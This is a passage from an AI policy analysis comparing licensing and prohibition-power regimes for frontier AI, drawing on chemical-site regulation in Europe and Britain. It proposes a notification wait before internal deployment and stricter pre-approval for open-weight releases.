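| Safeguard fails after approval or release | Authority can stop the affected part | Authority must suspend or revoke the licence, if the law lets it | Authority can stop the affected part |
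| Regulator has too few experts | Unsafe models may keep running | Safe models may wait, or approval becomes a formality | Both problems are possible |
| Small new developer | No cost without a serious fault | Cost of applying, unless exempt | Cost of applying, unless exempt |
| Release of open weights | Useless if the order comes late | Decision comes before release | Decision comes before release |

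A licence alone is poorly suited to frontier AI because the product changes so often. A developer can connect an approved model to new tools, give it to new users or remove a filter, and the original approval then no longer describes the system in use. The regulator also needs a quick way to stop part of a system, as Article 19 provides for part of an establishment.

Having both a licensing system and a prohibition power would give the most protection, as it does at many European chemical sites. But the permits for those sites are based on decades of engineering standards. A full licensing system for AI in 2026 would require officials to apply standards that researchers have not yet written, and would take up the time of the few people able to write them.

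A prohibition power with a short compulsory wait would be easier to run. Before first using a substantially more capable model internally, a developer would notify the regulator, hand over its risk assessment and wait, say, 30 days. The developer could do much of its own testing during the wait, so the real delay might be shorter. The regulator would have to forbid the use if it found a serious deficiency, and the developer could go ahead if it heard nothing by the end of the wait. British law requires a similar pause before an upper-tier chemical site opens, though there the operator has to wait for the authority's conclusions.

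The stricter British rule should apply to releases of open weights, because nobody can correct a mistake after the release. The developer should have to wait for the regulator's answer, even if it is late. This amounts to a licence for one kind of release, and it would hurt smaller developers who rely on open models. A capability threshold could limit that harm by exempting most open models, but regulators would need tests good enough to tell which models fall below it.
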